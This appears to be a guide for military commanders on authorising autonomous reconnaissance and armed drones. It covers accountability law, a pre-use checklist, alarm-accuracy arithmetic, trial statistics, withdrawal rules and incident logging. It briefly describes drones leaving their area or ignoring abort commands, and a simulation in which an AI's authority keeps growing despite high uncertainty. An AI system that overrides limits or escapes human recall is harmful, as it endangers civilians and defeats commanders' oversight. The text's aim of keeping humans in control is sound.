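### Who answers for a machine's error

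Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes two gaps in responsibility. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which a machine lacks. And because the attack comes some time after the commander authorises it, she can say she did not know what the weapon would do.

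One reply is that the commander chose to use the system, and *Warfare* (2026) suggests that she may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. This is convincing if she sent an armed drone knowing that most of its alarms were false, but much less convincing if a developer hid a fault from her.

The doctrine of command responsibility does not easily close the gap. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes and failed to act. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that knowing what a system could do is not enough to show that she should have known what it did. A fast machine may also cause harm before she has any warning.

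A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty, because international law attributes the conduct of its armed forces to the state. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would be responsible for the harm its autonomous weapons cause without anyone having to prove a crime. The Vincennes airliner shootdown offers a rough precedent. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Payment helps families, but it may do little to make the next commander careful if the money comes from a budget far removed from the commander's unit.

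A new treaty will not settle the matter soon. In November 2026 states meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not agree that it would be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations the month before. Existing law applies in the meantime, so the commander should keep a record of what she knew when she gave the order. The record would help to hold her responsible for a reckless decision and protect her if someone else withheld the facts.

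### Questions to ask before use

The commander can ask her staff and the developer the following questions, in this order. A bad answer to either of the first two rules out the proposed use. If a later answer is bad, she may be able to fix the problem by narrowing the task.

| | Question | Acceptable answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will the system do without a person? | "It searches this box and reports vehicles. An officer decides whether to fire." | "It supports the targeting process." |
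| 2 | Is this use lawful, and who approved it? | The legal adviser has reviewed this use and can produce any approval it needs | The approval covers a different use |
| 3 | Did testers use this software, camera and threshold? | The versions and settings match, or someone has tested the changes | "It's only a minor update." |
| 4 | Did they test it in conditions like ours? | Separate counts for smoke, netting and jamming, and a small local trial | One percentage for all conditions |
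| 5 | What share of its alarms will be right here? | An estimate that uses the traffic expected in this sector | "It's 95 per cent accurate." |
| 6 | What is the best alternative? | A comparison with a qualified crew, including one using a cable if it can reach | A comparison with a crew that has lost its link |
| 7 | Who will use its reports? | Named officers who have seen it fail, with measured error rates | Officers who have seen only a demonstration |
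| 8 | What is the worst it could do, and what would prevent that? | A safeguard that testers have tried with the link down | "The operator will step in." |
| 9 | What will it do if it loses the link or satellite navigation? | Written settings that the staff have tried in flight | The factory settings |
| 10 | What could disable all of our drones at once? | A list of shared parts, and a reserve that doesn't depend on them | More drones of the same type |
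| 11 | What will we lose if we wait? | An estimate of what the brigade would miss each day | "The enemy isn't waiting." |
| 12 | When will we stop using it? | Written limits, a named officer and a replacement | "We'll keep an eye on it." |

### Four ways to run the mission

The commander can send a remotely controlled drone, a supervised one, an autonomous one within set limits, or none. The following comparison combines two sets of invented figures from earlier examples. Suppose she must watch a wide sector around the crossing, where the link works 70 per cent of the time. In one day 1,000 objects pass through the sector, 20 of them targets. The software finds 95 per cent of the targets but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else, so only 28 per cent of its alarms are right. A remote operator finds 85 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else.

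| Choice | Targets reported | False reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | 12 | 7 | Reports nothing while the link is down |
| Supervised autonomy: the drone searches only while a person is connected and checking its alarms | 11 | Fewer than 1 | The same, and many alarms at once can overload the supervisor |
| Autonomy within set limits: the drone searches all day, and a person checks its stored pictures when it reconnects | 16 | Fewer than 1 | Some reports arrive late |
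| No drone | 0 | 0 | The brigade misses whatever no other source can see |

The table assumes that the objects pass at a steady rate, that the drone loses no time flying out of the jamming to transmit, and that the software and the person make unrelated mistakes. But a good decoy will fool both, so there will be more false reports than the table shows.

Even so, the figures support sending the drone to search and report by itself under jamming. It finds vehicles that nobody else can see, and a person can reject most of its mistakes before anyone acts on them. The commander should set its area, height, flying time and lost-link behaviour, and require a person to check every report before it goes to the guns.

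The same figures do not support letting an armed version attack by itself. During the 30 per cent of the day when it is jammed, it would select about 6 real targets and 15 harmless objects, and nobody could check its choices or recall it. A second look with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 28 to 88 per cent only if its mistakes were independent of the first look's, and the same software looking at the same object again will probably repeat its mistake.

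Remote control is still the better choice when the link is good, crews are available and the scene is unfamiliar. Supervised autonomy found slightly fewer targets here, but one supervisor may be able to watch several drones. Not sending a drone makes sense when scouts already cover the sector, or when the staff have no time to check its reports and might pass them straight to the guns.

### Weighing harm against benefit

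Whether a 28 per cent alarm is worth acting on depends on what the brigade does with it. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right, *B* the net benefit of acting on a real target, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting pays on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that pointing another camera at a false target wastes five minutes, and that the commander values finding a real vehicle at 30 minutes of camera time. The threshold is 5 / 35, or 14 per cent, and the alarm is more likely than that to be right, so the staff should check it. Now suppose the commander must decide whether to shell an object known to be far from any civilians. A wasted fire mission uses up shells and reveals where the guns are, and she judges this to be twice as bad as a hit is good. The threshold rises to 67 per cent, and the alarm's chance of being right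 is far below that.

For serious harms, the commander should use a cautious estimate of the probability, not the best estimate. For example, twenty watches without a crash behind enemy lines rule out only crash rates above about 14 per cent per watch. If a captured drone would give away the brigade's positions, she should plan for a rate closer to 14 per cent until she has more evidence.

This calculation suits things she may trade against one another, such as time, shells and drones. She must not use it to decide whether she may attack civilians, because a big enough value for *B* would then justify firing at almost anything, including a shape that was probably a tractor. The duty of distinction rules out such an attack however valuable a hit would be. The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be, but it is hard to see how an alarm that is wrong nearly three times in four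 could be enough by itself.

Proportionality requires weighing harm against advantage within each attack. A commander cannot excuse an excessive strike by pointing out that the drone saved ten of her soldiers that month, or that its average civilian toll is lower than the artillery's. The average is relevant to the duty of precaution, which favours choosing an autonomous weapon if it would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and she can feasibly use it. Advocates of precise weapons are right about that, provided they can show that the weapon is more precise in the conditions at hand.

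She should therefore remove the unlawful options first and compare costs and benefits only among the rest.

### The cost of waiting

Delay has consequences even when nobody records them. Suppose a full local trial of the drone would take two weeks. About 6 targets a day pass through the sector during jamming, and the drone with later checking would report 5 of them. If the brigade waited for the trial, it would miss about 70 sightings.

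The commander can authorise some uses before others. She can let the drone search tomorrow, with a person checking every picture, and use those flights as part of the trial, while withholding permission to attack until there is better evidence. Another trial justifies further delay only if its results could change her decision, so before ordering one, she should ask what result would make her refuse authorisation.

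Defense Secretary Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Every obstacle to approval must have an owner, a deadline and a way to appeal to a higher level. Each refusal requires a signed explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. If a request gets no answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the defense secretary's office.

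The memo also tells approvers to reuse earlier test results from other parts of the government and to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent reported that Hegseth, in a corrected copy dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

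One objection is that these rules favour approval, because a busy official with doubts will find it easier to say yes. A refusal requires a signature and an explanation, and it draws the attention of a task force whose job is to remove barriers. The department's summary, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces, does not mention any requirement to explain an approval.

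Hegseth's defenders can reply that the old incentives favoured refusal, because an official who blocked a counter-drone gun was unlikely to be blamed if a drone later hit the base. The memo also leaves the rules for using these weapons unchanged and does not allow anyone to break the law or compromise safety. According to ExecutiveGov, it counts delivering a system as success only if people can use it lawfully and safely, which takes training as well as hardware.

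Both sides describe a real bias. The commander can avoid both biases by having the responsible officer sign every approval or refusal, with an estimate of the harm from acting and from waiting. The memo does not cover her reconnaissance drone, but its time-limited approvals would suit the drone well. She might approve 30 days of searching with one software version, after which the permission lapses unless someone presents the results.

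### Where nearly everything is a target

The answer on autonomous attack could change in an enemy assembly area. If 900 of 1,000 objects there are targets, more than 99 per cent of the same software's alarms are correct. On that evidence, the commander could reasonably ask for approval to use the armed drone in a small, defined area for a short time.

She would first need to confirm the 900 from a source other than the drone. The figure can also go out of date quickly. If the enemy moves out and civilian traffic returns until only one object in ten is a target, the share of alarms that are correct falls to 68 per cent. The permission could become indefensible within hours, so its time limit should be shorter than the time in which the traffic could change.

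The error rate also depends on the type of harmless object. Testers may have measured the 5 per cent rate on tractors and cars, but an assembly area is more likely to contain military ambulances, which the law protects and which look much like other army vehicles. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmless objects are ambulances and the software flags 18 of them. The share of correct alarms would still be 97 per cent, even though the drone would be attacking ambulances. The commander needs a separate test on protected vehicles, and some way for the weapon to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. If the developer can provide neither, she should keep a person in control of each attack, even in an assembly area.

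### Revising the judgement

Once the drone is in use, its results should change how far the commander relies on it. A simple method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before anyone has seen a result. The estimate after some trials is then:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Suppose the drone succeeded in 48 of 50 tests. The estimate is 49 / 52, or 94 per cent. It then succeeds in 7 of its first 10 field missions. Adding these to the tests gives 55 successes in 60 trials and an estimate of 56 / 62, or 90 per cent. The estimate from the field missions alone is 8 / 12, or 67 per cent.

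Pooling the results makes sense if the tests and the missions involved the same software and kind of mission, in similar conditions, with the same definition of success. There is reason to doubt that they did, because a drone as good as the tests suggest would fail three or more times in ten missions only about 3 per cent of the time. The failures could still be bad luck, but the staff should look for a difference before they combine the numbers. Otherwise the 50 tests will outweigh the ten missions and hide the problem.

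The field estimate is also uncertain. With only ten missions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 89 per cent, so the staff should look at the individual failures. Suppose that the drone succeeded in all 6 missions in clear weather but in only 1 of 4 in smoke, and that all 50 tests took place in clear weather. The staff should then pool the clear-weather results, where 54 successes in 56 trials give an estimate of 95 per cent, and estimate the rate in smoke separately, which gives 33 per cent. Neither the pooled estimate of 90 per cent nor the field estimate of 67 per cent fits either condition. The commander should keep using the drone in clear weather and look for an alternative in smoke.

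Sometimes the tests are only partly relevant, for instance because the enemy is more active than the test troops were. The staff can then give each test less weight. If they count five tests as one mission, the 50 tests become 10 trials with 9.6 successes, and the combined estimate is 17.6 / 22, or 80 per cent. The weight is a judgement, so they should choose it before they see the field results. Otherwise, an officer who likes the drone will be tempted to pick a weight that keeps it in service.

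### A rule for withdrawal

People find reasons to keep a system they have come to depend on, so before the system's first mission, the commander should decide what would make her withdraw it. One simple rule is based on the number of failures in each block of ten missions. The table shows how often three versions of this rule would stop the drone at different true success rates.

| Stop after | True rate 94% | True rate 70% | True rate 50% |
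|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 10 | 12% | 85% | 99% |
| 3 failures in 10 | 2% | 62% | 95% |
| 4 failures in 10 | 0.2% | 35% | 83% |

The first column of results shows needless stops, and the other two show how often the rule catches a drone that has become much worse. If grounding the drone means losing only a few watches, the commander should choose the strict rule and accept some needless stops. The middle rule would have grounded the drone on the results of the ten field missions described above. If the staff check the latest ten missions after every flight instead of waiting for each block to end, they will catch problems sooner but also stop a good drone more often.

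Commanders should stop using the drone the first time certain events happen, such as the drone leaving its area, ignoring an abort command that reached it, or receiving a software change that nobody has tested. If an armed system attacks a civilian or a friendly vehicle, every unit with the same software should stop using it until someone finds the cause.

The officer on duty should be able to suspend the drone without asking anyone. Returning it to service should be harder, and should require an explanation of the fault and new tests in the conditions where it failed. A week without incident while the drone is grounded is not evidence that the fault is fixed. The bill that Senators Coons and Reed introduced would require the Pentagon to keep a means for people to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour, according to the text published by the U.S.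 Senate. This provision applies to the armed systems the bill covers, and it sets no number of failures at which anyone must shut a system down.

A commander might prefer software that adjusts its own authority as conditions change. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated this for a planner and an AI system that together judged whether a cyberattack on air defences would be proportionate. In their model, the AI's authority changes at this rate:

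change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18. If uncertainty rose to 1 and the other values stayed the same, the rate would still be slightly above zero. With these weights, even modest trust can outweigh extreme uncertainty. In the simulation, authority fell only after trust collapsed, and then abruptly. Military advantage dropped sharply while expected civilian harm stayed high.

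Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers for an imaginary operation, so their results are not evidence of how real teams behave. But the model illustrates two mistakes that a commander can avoid. The first is letting trust in the drone override a limit, such as a rule to stop flying in smoke. Her limits should be absolute. The second is withdrawing the drone suddenly with nothing to replace it, which leaves the crossing unwatched. She should have a replacement ready, such as a patrol or a crew with a cable-controlled drone.

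### What to log and report

None of these rules works without records. For every mission that the brigade orders, including those that never leave the ground, the staff should log:

- the software version, settings, area and time limits, and who authorised the flight;
- the weather, the traffic, and when the link and satellite navigation failed;
- each alarm with its picture and confidence score, what the officer did about it, and what the object turned out to be;
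- vehicles that other sources found and the drone missed;
- failures, near misses, and every occasion when somebody intervened or refused to use the drone.

After a serious error, the staff should copy the drone's data before anyone restarts or updates it, because either can erase evidence. They should report the error up the chain of command, and to the legal adviser if civilians may have been harmed. They should also report it to the testers as well as the developer, because the developer has a commercial reason to call the fault minor. Article 87 of the 1977 protocol also requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law by people under their control and to report them where necessary.

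Other brigades with the same software should hear about a fault the same day, even before anyone knows the cause. Engineers may need weeks to explain it fully, and the brigades lose little by grounding their drones for a night.
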